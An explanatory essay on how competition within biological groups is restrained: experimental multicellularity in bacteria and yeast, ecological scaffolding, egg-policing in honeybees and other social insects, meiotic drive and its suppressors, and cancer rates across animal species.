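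Genes that animals now use to hold cells together, guide development and suppress cancer often existed in their single-celled ancestors, as Ratcliff, Conlin and Herron point out in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on multicellularity. Because these genes could take on new uses, some controls on competition between cells did not have to evolve from scratch after groups had formed.

### Bacteria that reproduce by way of their cheats

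Experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* are meant to show how a group might first acquire a life cycle. In an unshaken tube of broth, the bacteria use up the oxygen below the surface. Mutants then arise that make too much of a cell glue, and their daughter cells stick together in a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Making the glue slows a cell's growth, so further mutants that stop making it but stay in the mat outgrow the others until the mat weakens and collapses.

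In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) asked whether these cheats could act as a germ line. A mat cannot reproduce by itself, but a cheat that leaves it could found a new mat if one of its descendants starts making glue again.

In their experiment, one glue-making type founded each line and had six days to grow a mat. The line survived only if the mat was intact and had produced some cheats. The researchers moved only the cheats to a fresh tube, where glue-makers had to reappear within three days. They founded the next mat from a single colony of the most common glue-maker. In a first trial with 120 lines, every line had died out by the sixth round, mostly because cheats didn't appear in time.

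In the main experiment, the researchers added selection between lines by dividing 120 lines into 15 sets of eight and replacing each line that failed with a randomly chosen survivor from the same set. On average, about five of the eight lines in a set were replaced in every round. After ten rounds, the surviving lines left more daughter mats than their ancestors did, but their mats contained fewer cells. Selection between lines had favoured a trait that reduced cell growth.

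A parallel treatment was identical except that glue-makers founded both stages and the researchers discarded the cheats. Lines improved there too, but as a by-product of better cells. Cheats appeared in fewer of these lines and took longer to arise, so some suppression of cheating may have begun to evolve. The treatment that kept cheats produced the more elaborate result, because cheating became a regular stage in the life of the group.

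The best line had evolved a genetic switch. A mutation in the gene *mutS*, which normally helps correct copying errors, made errors more frequent in a run of seven identical DNA letters in a second gene, *wspR*. Adding one letter to the run turned glue production off, and losing that letter turned it back on. The switch arose in only one line, whose descendants filled all eight places in its set. When the researchers restored the normal copy of *mutS*, the line moved between the stages more slowly and less reliably.

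Nobody designed the switch, but the researchers supplied nearly everything that made it useful. The tubes kept the groups apart, the transfers imposed a one-cell bottleneck and a timetable, and the replacement rule let successful lines take the place of failed ones. In the wild, such replacement would depend on vacant places and a means of reaching them. Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues later allowed cells from different lines to compete intensely during the dispersal stage, as described in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*. Selection then favoured fast cell growth at the expense of the groups. Both the mats and the cells that founded the next ones had to be kept apart by lineage.

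Hammerschmidt and colleagues described the outcome as a decoupling of the fitness of the group from the fitness of its cells. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), which Hammerschmidt and several of those colleagues co-wrote, sets out the limits of that metaphor. One difficulty is what counts as a cell's fitness. The 2014 experiment measured it as the number of cells in a mat after six days. Over many rounds, though, a cell in a line that persists leaves more descendants than a cell in a line that dies out, however well the second cell grew in its first week. Over that longer period, the cells did not lose by restraint, because their success had come to depend on the survival of the line.

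### Yeast that races to the bottom

Will Ratcliff's group at Georgia Tech left more of the life cycle to the organisms in its yeast experiments. In *How Did Multicellular Life Evolve?*, an interview with Quanta Magazine, Ratcliff explains that his group grows yeast in shaken tubes of sugar water, lets the tubes stand, and transfers whatever has sunk to the bottom. Large clusters sink faster than single cells. The tubes stood for five minutes at first, and the researchers shortened the time as the yeast got better at sinking.

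In the early experiments, clusters arose through a single mutation that stops daughter cells from separating from their mothers, which produces a branching structure that Ratcliff calls snowflake yeast. As the cells keep dividing, they crowd one another until a branch snaps off and becomes a new cluster. The base of the broken branch is one cell, so the new cluster is almost a clone, and new mutations end up in separate clusters instead of spreading through all of them.

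This experiment gives the best evidence of them all that a bottleneck can arise without foresight. The researchers selected for size, not relatedness, and the bottleneck resulted from the way branches break. Ratcliff, Conlin and Herron report that green algae in the laboratory have also evolved life cycles based on growth and fracture. But the branching geometry also leaves little conflict within a snowflake for evolution to suppress, so the yeast offers less evidence on how policing might begin.

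Ratcliff's long-term experiment starts one step later, because the researchers wanted to study how simple groups become complex. They engineered the cluster mutation into a single clone and used it to found 15 populations with different ways of getting energy. By the 2025 interview, the populations had passed 9,000 generations. Some snowflakes grow large enough to see with the naked eye. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* explains how they keep growing at that size. The metabolism of a large cluster changes the density of the liquid around it, which creates currents that carry nutrients further than diffusion could.

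A second yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, has also evolved clusters under the same kind of selection, although its lineage separated from that of baker's yeast more than 100 million years ago. Wang, Driscoll and Travisano (2024), in *Genomic sequencing reveals convergent adaptation during experimental evolution*, traced the change to mutations in two genes, one of which, *ACE2*, also produces snowflakes in baker's yeast. The first step towards a group can therefore be easy and repeatable when selection favours it. Clusters may sometimes spread because of some other advantage, without selection for size. According to *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* (2026), snowflakes outcompeted single cells when both carried a mutation in a gene that helps to start cell division.

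Cheats from outside can still attach to a clonal cluster. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes a single-celled strain that evolved alongside the snowflakes in the *K. lactis* experiments. It sticks to their clusters, sinks with them and grows faster than they do. The bottleneck controls conflict among the descendants of one founder, but a snowflake has no skin or immune system to keep outside cells off.

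### When the surroundings supply the life cycle

If researchers had to provide tubes, timetables and replacements, something in nature must have done the same work before groups could do it for themselves. In *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality* (2020), Black, Bourrat and Rainey propose that the environment can do this, which they call ecological scaffolding. They start with an environment in which food comes in separate patches and cells occasionally disperse from one patch to another. The patches keep groups distinct, and the dispersers found new groups that resemble the old ones because they descend from them. Groups therefore vary, reproduce and pass on their traits before their cells have any adaptation to living together.

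*Individuality Through Ecology* explains that the number of dispersers a patch sends out depends on how many of its cells are alive at dispersal. This can reward slower growth, as a simplified example shows. Suppose one cell founds each patch, the food supports about a million cells (20 doublings), and cells starve once it is gone. A fast type doubles every hour and a slow type every two hours. If dispersal comes after 10 hours, a fast patch holds 1,024 cells and a slow one holds 32, so the fast type spreads. If it comes after 40 hours, the fast patch has been starving for 20 hours, while the slow patch has just reached its peak.

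Slow growth wins in the second case only because the two types live in different patches. If one cell of each type landed in the same patch, the fast type would eat nearly all the food within 20 hours and both types would starve. Founding by single cells also matters in Black, Bourrat and Rainey's model. When single cells found the groups and dispersal events are far enough apart, conditions favour a reproductive division of labour, in which some cells specialise in founding new groups and others don't reproduce.

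Rainey gives a natural example in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. Bacteria in a pond form a mat around each reed because the mat gives them access to oxygen at the surface. Mats eventually grow too heavy and sink, and cells from a surviving mat colonise the empty reed. The reeds keep the mats separate, as the tubes did in the laboratory, and the death of a mat opens a place for another, as the failure of a line did. Cells that make longer-lasting mats can spread even if they grow more slowly.

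He also reports a very simple test of selection among groups. His laboratory put equal numbers of red and green bacteria into 60 small wells. The bacteria differed only in their fluorescent protein, and the green ones grew slightly faster. Every two days, the researchers kept 30 communities, transferred two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the other 30. When they chose the 30 at random, green had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, which looks yellow, both colours persisted.

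The researchers restrained the green bacteria from outside by choosing which communities survived, so the bacteria did not have to do it themselves. Rainey expects that further selection would favour mutations that tie the two colours together, for example by making them stick to each other, and that the communities would then need less outside help. The 35 rounds do not test this prediction. The switch in *Pseudomonas* comes closest to demonstrating it, because those bacteria evolved a more reliable way of following the imposed cycle.

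It is also uncertain how often such conditions last long enough in nature. *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Tuning of Proto-Developmental Life Cycles* models a cycle like the one in the *Pseudomonas* experiments, in which each type of cell changes the environment in ways that help the other. Once the cycle closes, selection strongly favours rapid switching between types, but it is unclear how common closed cycles are outside the laboratory.

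However, a scaffold need not cover the whole habitat. In one simulation in *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, 980 patches range from rich to poor, and only some have the right conditions for scaffolding. Cells start in the richest patches and spread towards the poorer ones, so a population can migrate into the patches that allow scaffolding without any change in the environment.

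## How do insect colonies and genomes restrain members that would gain by cheating?

The cells of a body are so alike genetically that few would gain by cheating. But honeybee workers in a colony mostly have different fathers, and the genes in a genome are not relatives. In both groups, a member can reproduce more at the expense of the rest, and it is restrained mainly by other members, which gain by stopping it.

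### Why honeybee workers eat each other's eggs

A honeybee colony has one queen and tens of thousands of workers, who are her daughters. The workers cannot mate, but they have ovaries, and in bees, wasps and ants an unfertilised egg develops into a male, so a worker can still have sons. Whether the other workers gain by rearing those sons depends on relatedness.

A male bee has one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to every daughter. Workers with the same father therefore share all the genes they got from him and, on average, half of those they got from the queen, so their relatedness is 0.75. Workers with different fathers share genes only through the queen, and their relatedness is 0.25. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to the queen's son, who is her brother. Her relatedness to another worker's son is half her relatedness to that worker, which is 0.375 for a full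 sister's son and 0.125 for a half-sister's son.

Suppose the queen has mated with *n* males, each of whom fathers an equal share of the workers. A fraction 1/*n* of a worker's nestmates are then her full sisters, and her average relatedness to workers' sons is

0.375/*n* + 0.125(1 − 1/*n*) = 0.125 + 0.25/*n*.

If the queen has mated with two males, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.25, the same as to the queen's sons. With more than two mates, it is lower. In that case, a worker who destroys another worker's egg, so that the colony rears a son of the queen instead, replaces a nephew with a closer relative. Relatedness alone then favors policing, even if policing doesn't increase the number of young the colony rears.

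| Males the queen mates with | Relatedness among workers | Relatedness to queen's sons | Average relatedness to workers' sons | Workers expected to lay if nobody polices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 54% |

Before anyone had seen honeybee workers police one another, biologists predicted that they would, because queens mate with 10 to 20 males. C. K. Starr raised the idea in 1984, Francis Ratnieks worked out the genetics in 1988, and Ratnieks and Visscher published a test in *Nature* in 1989.

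Researchers took eggs from colonies with a queen and from queenless colonies, where workers lay. They used forceps to move both kinds into neighbouring cells of one comb, then put the comb into another colony, behind a mesh that kept that colony's queen out. An hour later, many of the workers' eggs had gone, while the queens' eggs remained. According to Ratnieks's lecture slides, *Male Production*, all 15 colonies in the study discriminated against workers' eggs.

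In tests of this kind, bees killed about 98% of the workers' eggs but also about half of the queens' eggs, which would make policing wasteful. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (2014) repeated the measurement with eggs that nobody had moved. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers removed only 9.6% of the queen's eggs from the cells for males and 4.1% from the cells for workers, and within three days the queen had laid again in most of the emptied cells. Handling the eggs probably caused much of the earlier loss. Policing therefore causes only a small loss of fitness. Frank's model requires that loss to stay below 1 − *r*, which is a high limit for honeybees because their workers have low relatedness.

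Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used variants of an enzyme to identify the mothers of 1,950 eggs from four colonies. From the eggs that could not have been the queen's, and the speed at which workers' eggs disappear, he estimated that workers lay about 7% of all male eggs, though the data would fit anything from 4% to 14%. Yet only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. Roughly one worker in ten thousand lays these eggs, or three or four bees in a colony of the size he studied, and at the rate he measured, half of their eggs are gone in under half an hour. Visscher calls the situation a stalemate, since workers keep laying eggs but almost never produce an adult son.

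### Fewer workers try when trying fails

Policing could work by removing the eggs that workers lay. Over many generations, it could also remove the advantage of laying them, so that fewer workers try. The second effect is more interesting for the transitions argument, because it would mean that suppression makes members less competitive as well as removing the results of their competition.

Measuring the effect of interference requires knowing how many workers would lay eggs if nobody interfered. In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate this for workers that stop working once they lay. In their calculation, *e* is the number of layers and *w* is the number of workers that keep working.

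1. One more layer gets about 1/*e* of the colony's males. She replaces average males with sons, so her gain is the difference between her relatedness to the two, divided by *e*.
2. The colony loses one of its *w* workers and rears fewer young queens and males. Her loss is her relatedness to both, added together and divided by *w*.
3. The number of layers stops rising when the gain equals the loss. In a large colony, where workers would soon be producing most of the males, the share of workers that lay settles at (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the relatedness among workers.

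This is where the percentages in the table come from. As in Frank's model, competition disappears only if relatedness, *r*, is 1. Even among full sisters, whose *r* is 0.75, one worker in seven should lay eggs. Kinship alone is enough to keep most workers from laying, but it can't explain a colony in which almost none lay.

Queenless honeybee colonies provide a rough check, because policing stops there and the workers rear a last batch of males before the colony dies. About 40% of the workers lay eggs, compared with a predicted 54%. In colonies with a queen, only 0.01% to 0.1% do. Policing may not account for the whole difference, because workers in a queenless colony have also lost the alternative of raising the queen's young.

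In a 2006 paper in *Nature*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared ten species, nine wasps and the honeybee, in colonies that had their queens. In species where nestmates killed a larger share of workers' eggs, a smaller share of workers laid any. More workers laid in the species whose workers were more closely related, which would be explained by close relatives policing less. In queenless colonies, closer relatives showed more restraint, as kinship theory predicts. Ten species is a small sample, and a correlation across species can't by itself establish whether policing or restraint came first, but the reversal between colonies with and without queens is hard to explain without policing.

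*When Resistance Is Useless* calls this kind of restraint acquiescence: individuals give up attempts that policing would defeat. Acquiescence also seems to explain why so few larvae become queens. A female larva would usually leave more descendants as a queen than as a worker, and if honeybee larvae could choose, about 56% of them should develop into queens. Only about one in 10,000 does, because adult workers control the food and a larva in an ordinary cell never gets enough. In the stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, queens and workers are the same size and grow up in identical closed cells, so the adults cannot ration their food. Up to 20% of *Melipona* females become queens, close to the prediction for an unpoliced species whose queens mate once. Colonies need only one or two new queens a year, and the workers kill the surplus.

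Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared 109 species of ants, bees and wasps. Relatedness favours worker policing in species whose workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Policing occurred in all seven such species with behavioural data, and in only seven of the 34 others. Workers' sons made up 0.14% of males where relatedness favours policing and 14% where it does not.

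Relatedness does not fully explain policing, though. In *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, Hammond and Keller (2004) compared it with another explanation, that workers police because unchecked laying by workers makes the colony less productive. Across 50 species, they found no apparent effect of relatedness on who produced the males. The larger comparison did find an effect, but relatedness left much of the variation unexplained, and workers of the hornet *Vespa crabro* police although their queens usually mate once. The evidence is weaker for another suggestion, that honeybees are only removing eggs that would not hatch, because they leave dead eggs alone if a queen laid them.

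Of the two remaining explanations for policing, only the first, that it makes the colony more productive, requires competition between colonies, as in Frank's model. The second is that policing replaces a worker's nephews with her brothers, which benefits her even when her colony does no better than its neighbours. Honeybee policing probably has both advantages.

### Whether monogamy or enforcement came first

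Biologists call a society eusocial if some members specialise in helping others reproduce. Enforcement has almost no part in the leading account of how such societies began. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma holds that lifetime monogamy, in which the founding female only ever mates with one male, made their evolution possible.

The argument uses Hamilton's rule, which states when selection favours helping relatives. A daughter who stays at home gains *b* extra siblings and gives up *c* offspring of her own. Helping spreads when *b* times her relatedness to siblings exceeds *c* times her relatedness to offspring. If her mother mated once, her relatedness is 0.75 to a sister and 0.25 to a brother. The average is 0.5, the same as her relatedness to her own offspring, so helping spreads if she can rear even slightly more siblings than offspring. With two fathers in the colony, the average falls to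 0.375, and she must rear a third more siblings than the offspring she gives up. With ten, it is 0.275, and she must rear about 80% more.

In 2008, Hughes and colleagues tested the idea that monogamy helps eusociality evolve by reconstructing the family tree of the bees, wasps and ants. They inferred that eusociality had arisen eight times, each time from an ancestor whose queens mated once. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* points out that if nearly all the ancestral species mated once, the result would be the same whether or not monogamy mattered. One could use the same reasoning to credit any trait the whole group shares.

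Models disagree about whether monogamy promotes worker sterility. An earlier mathematical analysis found no consistent effect. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, redid it with genes of intermediate effect and concluded that monogamy does promote sterility. *Hamilton's rule is essential but insufficient for understanding monogamy's role* reviews work in which the answer depends on who imposes the sterility. Monogamy helps if workers give up reproduction themselves or if older sisters force younger ones to, but the mother's number of mates makes no difference if she imposes the sterility. Boomsma is unpersuaded by models in which the mother is in control. In *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera* (2025), he objects that a recent one, in which mothers underfeed their daughters, describes situations that have not occurred in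 nature.

*Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* finds that helping could in principle evolve when a queen's offspring have two or three fathers, if helpers were productive enough. At the productivity observed in the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*, it could evolve only when they have one. So monogamy is probably not logically required for helping to evolve, but it may well have been necessary in practice.

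On this account, monogamy came first and policing later. Daughters stayed to help mothers who had mated once, and in some lineages workers lost the ability to mate. In lineages such as the honeybee's, queens later took many mates, relatedness within the colony fell, and policing held it together. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, who study coercion, find little evidence that it played a significant role when insect societies first evolved. Members of simple societies, such as those of paper wasps, do coerce one another, but these species have been social for tens of millions of years and could have evolved the behaviour since.

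There is some dispute about how cleanly the stages divide. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, agrees that monogamy removes conflict over whether to help, but notes that family members, unlike members of a clone, are not genetically identical. A worker who replaces her mother gets offspring instead of siblings at no loss, but her sisters lose because they get nieces and nephews instead of siblings. Even a monogamous colony therefore needed some way to settle who could replace the queen. Bourke also thinks that settling such conflicts made colonies larger and more productive, and that the larger size left each worker less chance of reproducing.

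Honeybees are an easier test of the transitions argument than genomes. They show that enforcement can preserve a group after its members have become less alike, but because the colony already existed, they don't show that enforcement can create a group among strangers.

### How a gene can cheat at meiosis

Most animals and plants carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, puts one copy in each. Normally both copies have an equal chance of being passed on, which is Mendel's first law. A gene then spreads by helping the organism leave more offspring, which benefits every other gene in the organism, rather than by getting into more than its half of the eggs or sperm.

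Veller (2022) points out in *Mendel's First Law* that the law needs an explanation because it has exceptions. In meiotic drive, a gene gets into more than half of the eggs or sperm. A well-studied case in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is *Segregation Distorter*, a group of genes that travel together on one chromosome. In males with one copy of this chromosome, these genes kill the sperm that carry the partner chromosome if it has a particular stretch of repeated DNA. These males are less fertile, but most of their remaining sperm carry *Segregation Distorter*.

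A driver gene fails to spread only if it harms its carriers surprisingly badly. Let *k* be the share of a carrier's offspring that inherit the driver, and let *v* be the carrier's fitness relative to that of an animal without the driver. While the driver is rare, almost every carrier has one copy and mates with a non-carrier.

1. In a population of steady size, an ordinary animal leaves two surviving offspring on average, and a carrier leaves 2*v*.
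2. A share *k* of those offspring inherit the driver, so each carrier is replaced by 2*kv* new carriers.
3. The driver spreads as long as 2*kv* is greater than 1.

An ordinary gene has a *k* of 0.5, so the condition becomes *v* > 1 and the gene spreads only if it helps its carrier. With a *k* of 0.9, the driver spreads as long as *v* is above 1/1.8, or about 0.56. If carriers leave 60% of the normal number of offspring, 100 of them produce 120 young, of which 108 carry the driver. The number of carriers therefore grows by 8% a generation, even though the driver harms them. When every offspring inherits it, a driver can halve its carriers' fitness without becoming rarer.

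Selection between organisms is therefore too weak, on its own, to keep meiosis fair. Something inside the genome has to oppose the drivers.

### The parliament of genes

In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament, in which a few members may conspire for their own benefit, but the rest share an interest in stopping them and outnumber them.

A gene on a different chromosome from the driver benefits from suppressing it, because the gene enters half of the eggs or sperm with or without the drive but leaves fewer copies when its carrier has fewer offspring. Suppose carriers of the driver have a fitness of 0.6, and a mutation on another chromosome blocks the drive but lowers fitness by 2%. Carriers with that suppressor have a fitness of 0.98. Half of their young inherit the suppressor, so it leaves about 1.6 times as many copies as it would if it didn't block the drive,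 and it spreads. The driver then enters only half of the eggs or sperm and still has a small fitness disadvantage, so it declines.

A gene that suppresses a driver spreads because it leaves more copies of itself, whether or not that benefits the genome as a whole, just as a policing worker gains by rearing brothers instead of nephews. Suppression therefore doesn't need the high relatedness that keeps a body's cells cooperating. An organism's genes are passed on through the same offspring, so most of them benefit from helping it reproduce, but drivers can spread even when they reduce its fertility.

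Leigh's model showed that selection could favour the suppressor of a gene that distorts the sex ratio. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, examined whether suppressors usually win against genes that gain by pushing a trait away from the value that is best for the organism. They reached the same condition for spread as the one above, in different symbols. A suppressor then spreads whenever it harms the organism less than the distortion does.

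A gene that distorts inheritance and lowers its carrier's fitness by only 1% survives if suppressing it would lower fitness by 2%. But selection among distorters favours stronger ones, up to a point, because they get into more offspring. Once the damage exceeds 2%, a suppressor begins to spread and the distorter goes extinct. Scott and West also found that strong distorters usually disappear faster than weak ones.

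Distortion can still persist until a suppressor arises by mutation. Scott and West use Leigh's terms, calling the genes that would gain from a particular distortion the cabal and the rest the commonwealth. If the cabal makes up a fraction θ of the genome, and new distorters and new suppressors arise equally often per gene, the average distortion over long periods is about θ/(1 − θ) of what it would be without suppression. Genome size and the overall mutation rate don't affect this ratio, because increasing either one speeds up the appearance of distorters and suppressors equally.

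In nature, only a small share of the genome would gain from distorting the sex ratio. Genes on the fruit fly's Y chromosome, which would gain from an excess of sons, make up about 0.1% of the genome. In human females, the X chromosomes and the genes outside the nucleus, which would gain from an excess of daughters, make up about 4%, and by the formula about 4% of the distortion would remain. If the genes that gain made up half the genome, all of the distortion would remain. The result also depends on how easily suppressors arise. If a new distorter were ten times as likely per gene as a new suppressor, the 4% group would succeed in distorting the sex ratio about 40% of the time.

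So the majority wins here under two conditions. Most genes must lose from the distortion, and a way to block it must be fairly easy to evolve and place little burden on the organism. The burden is probably small. One known suppressor in fruit flies destroys the driver's messenger RNA, the copy of the gene that a cell uses to make protein, before it can take effect.

The model leaves out sperm-killers such as *Segregation Distorter*, which gain by destroying rivals rather than by changing a trait. Leigh's reasoning still applies to them, and there is direct evidence that suppressors matter. In the preprint *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (2025), Chang, Handler and colleagues surveyed 90 strains of fruit fly. Flies could resist by losing the DNA that marks sperm for killing or by evolving suppressors elsewhere in the genome. The survey found widespread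 suppressors rather than loss of that DNA.

Besides the majority, genes close to the driver's victim on the same chromosome also resist the driver. They die with the victim, so they gain directly by blocking the drive. In Veller's model, suppressors spread faster the closer they are to the driver's position. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* (Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders, 2018) describes a driver in fission yeast that makes a poison and an antidote, so that spores without the driver die. Its suppressor makes only an antidote, which saves only the spores that inherit the suppressor. The suppressor therefore weakens the driver but also ends up in more than its fair share of the surviving spores.

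Such arrangements restrain drivers well enough that most organisms appear built for their own reproduction. But they do not always eliminate drivers, and *Ancient gene drives* notes that some seem to have persisted for hundreds of thousands of years.

### Mitochondria from one parent

Mitochondria have their own genes and divide inside the cell, so two lineages in one cell could compete as a host's symbionts do. In most animals and plants, offspring inherit mitochondria from only one parent, usually the mother, so the two parents' lineages don't compete.

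Bourke counts competition among mitochondria, along with meiotic drive and genes that copy themselves around the genome, among the conflicts that earlier transitions had to settle before bodies could form. The conflict-free start of a body from one cell depends on those settlements. Passing mitochondria only through mothers made them alike, which removed the competition among them but created a new conflict with the nuclear genes. Mitochondria inherited this way gain nothing from sons, so their genes are among the human genes that would benefit from extra daughters.

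### Likeness, policing and lotteries

The cases so far show three ways to stop competition within a group: making the members alike, policing them, and leaving it to chance which ones reproduce. Making members alike removes the variation that Lewontin lists as a requirement for selection. Policing and chance leave the variation in place but stop it from affecting how many offspring each member has.

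| | Making members alike | Policing | Randomising who reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Single-cell bottleneck, mitochondria from one parent, monogamous founders | Egg-eating, rationing of larvae, suppressor genes | Fair meiosis, symbionts set aside at random for the eggs |
| Why cheating doesn't pay | The neighbours carry the same genes | Others cancel the gain | A cheat's chances are no better than anyone else's |
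| What it needs | A fresh start in each generation, and no mixing afterwards | Detection, and enforcers who benefit | A draw that members cannot influence |
| How it breaks down | Mutation, or entry by outsiders | Evasion, or too few enforcers | A member that rigs the draw |

Genetic similarity among members takes the least effort to maintain of these restraints, because nobody has to detect the cheats. It also works against new forms of cheating. But it weakens as mutations accumulate, and it doesn't work for groups whose members have to be different. A genome needs thousands of different genes, and an animal cell needs both a nucleus and mitochondria.

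Policing can hold such mixed groups together, but it takes constant upkeep. Workers must tell a queen's eggs from a worker's, and workers whose eggs pass for a queen's, as the Cape honeybee's do, escape policing. In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, a few larvae in worker-sized cells develop into miniature queens, and these head about a fifth of the colonies. A single queen can keep order in a small nest by eating eggs, but not among 50,000 workers. Workers can police one another even in a colony that large, because the number of police grows with the colony. In all the examples here, the workers or queens that do the policing benefit from it. There is no reason to expect enforcement to last where nobody benefits from enforcing.

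Only some of these cases would count as punishment. When an egg is eaten, the layer loses nothing beyond that egg, and a suppressor gene just returns the driver to its fair half. But in the queenless ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, workers hold down a nestmate who tries to overthrow the breeding female, which ends the challenge. Cancelling the gain from cheating is often enough, and it is less likely than punishment to harm the group.

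A lottery has a different strength, which is that it works without any information about the members. Fair meiosis gives a gene the same chance of being passed on whether it is harmful, useful or new, so the gene can do better only by helping the whole organism have more offspring. The weakness is that a gene can bias meiosis in its own favor, and such a gene, called a driver, can spread while doing enormous harm to the rest of the genome. Mixing genes between paired chromosomes helps, since it can separate a killer gene from whatever protects its own chromosome. Otherwise, fair meiosis depends on policing by suppressor genes, which spread when a new driver does enough damage that suppressing it is an advantage.

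## How complete and how lasting is the suppression?

The arrangements that restrain competition inside genomes, bodies and insect colonies work, but none works completely. Some cells, workers and genes evade them, and a few have founded lineages that outlive the body or colony they came from.

### Cancer in almost every kind of body

A cancer is a line of cells that keeps multiplying despite the body's controls and invades other tissue. In *Cancer across the tree of life*, Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) describe it as cheating on the cooperation that holds a body together. Cooperating cells limit their own division, die when they should, specialise, share resources and look after the material around them. The researchers looked for breakdowns of this cooperation in the seven lineages that evolved complex bodies independently: animals, land plants, green, red and brown algae, and two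 groups of fungi. Cells that fail to specialise properly occur in every form of multicellular life. But the review includes any abnormal growth, even plant galls, so it doesn't show that every lineage gets cancer in the medical sense.

The figures for mammals are more exact. In *Cancer risk across mammals*, Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2021) used zoo records of 110,148 adults from 191 species, with post-mortem findings for 11,840 of those animals. The share of deaths to which cancer contributed ranged from zero in 47 species to 57% in the kowari, a small Australian marsupial. The share was above 10% in 41 species. Many of the zeros probably reflect small samples. Of the species with more than 82 post-mortem records, only two had no cancer, the blackbuck (an antelope) and the Patagonian mara (a large rodent).

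Compton, Harris and colleagues (2023) collected 16,049 post-mortem reports from 99 zoos and similar institutions for *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*. The reports covered 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians, with at least 20 animals per species. In the median species, 3.2% of the animals had a malignant tumour, according to *Bigger, Heavier Animals May Get More Cancer Than Others*, a summary by AACR, which published the final version of the paper. The median was 7% for mammals and zero for amphibians. For comparison, about 39% of people in the United States will receive a cancer diagnosis in their lifetime.

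Zoo animals eat, breed and die differently from wild ones, and nobody has comparable figures for wild populations. But zoo animals do not seem to get cancer just because they are kept alive too long. In most of the species that Compton and colleagues studied, the great majority of animals that died with a tumour had not reached the average lifespan.

A few species come close to having no cancer. Aktipis and colleagues cite more than 380 post-mortem examinations of naked mole rats that found no malignant tumours, although some animals had early growths. Veterinarians have since reported a few cancers in captive naked mole rats.

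### Why large bodies don't get proportionally more cancer

Every cell division can introduce a mutation, so animals with more cells and longer lives should get more cancer. This holds within species. For example, large dogs get more cancer than small ones. In the 1970s the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that it doesn't seem to hold between species. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, but their cancer risk is not markedly different.

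Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, uses a simple formula to explain why this is surprising. If each of a body's *n* cells has a probability *p* of becoming malignant, the chance that at least one of them does is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each cell's chance *p* of becoming cancerous is one in a million, a body of 10,000 cells has a 1% risk of cancer, a body of one million cells has a 63% risk, and a body of three million has a 95% risk. If a small species had a 2.5% risk and cells were equally dangerous in all species, an animal with 100 times as many cells would have a 92% risk, and one with 3,000 times as many would almost certainly get cancer.

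Body mass explained less than 1% of the variation in cancer between mammal species in the data of Vincze and colleagues. Larger mammals had slightly less cancer, though the trend was not significant. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), the final version of the survey by Compton's team, reports more tumours in heavier species, but for malignant tumours the link appears only after adjusting for the length of pregnancy.

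Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, reanalysed data on 263 species from this survey and concluded that larger species do get more cancer. Simons replies that the paradox allows for some increase, and that by his reading their figures rise only from about 2.5% to about 7% while body mass grows roughly 3,000-fold. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Paradoxical indeed*. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, found that heavier mammals have more malignant tumours but die of cancer less often, with wide uncertainty about both results. The direction of the trend is still in dispute, but every estimate is far below what we would expect if cells in large and small animals were equally likely to become cancerous.

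The usual explanation is that species evolved stronger defences as they grew larger or longer-lived. Butler and colleagues found fewer tumours in birds and mammals whose lineages had evolved more in body size. They estimate that an Asian elephant has the cancer rate expected of an animal a tenth of its size. Compton and colleagues object that the measure treats lineages that shrank the same as lineages that grew.

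Researchers have identified some of the defences, with varying confidence. Elephants carry 20 copies of *TP53*, a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or kill themselves. *TP53 copy number expansion* proposes that the extra copies helped elephants become so large. Nunney (2022) disputes this in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*. He found that most of the extra copies are badly truncated and could have accumulated by chance.

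The bowhead whale, which can live for more than 200 years, relies instead on accurate DNA repair. In experiments discussed in *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026), whale cells needed fewer mutations than human cells to turn cancerous. But whale cells repair broken DNA more accurately, so they probably acquire fewer mutations.

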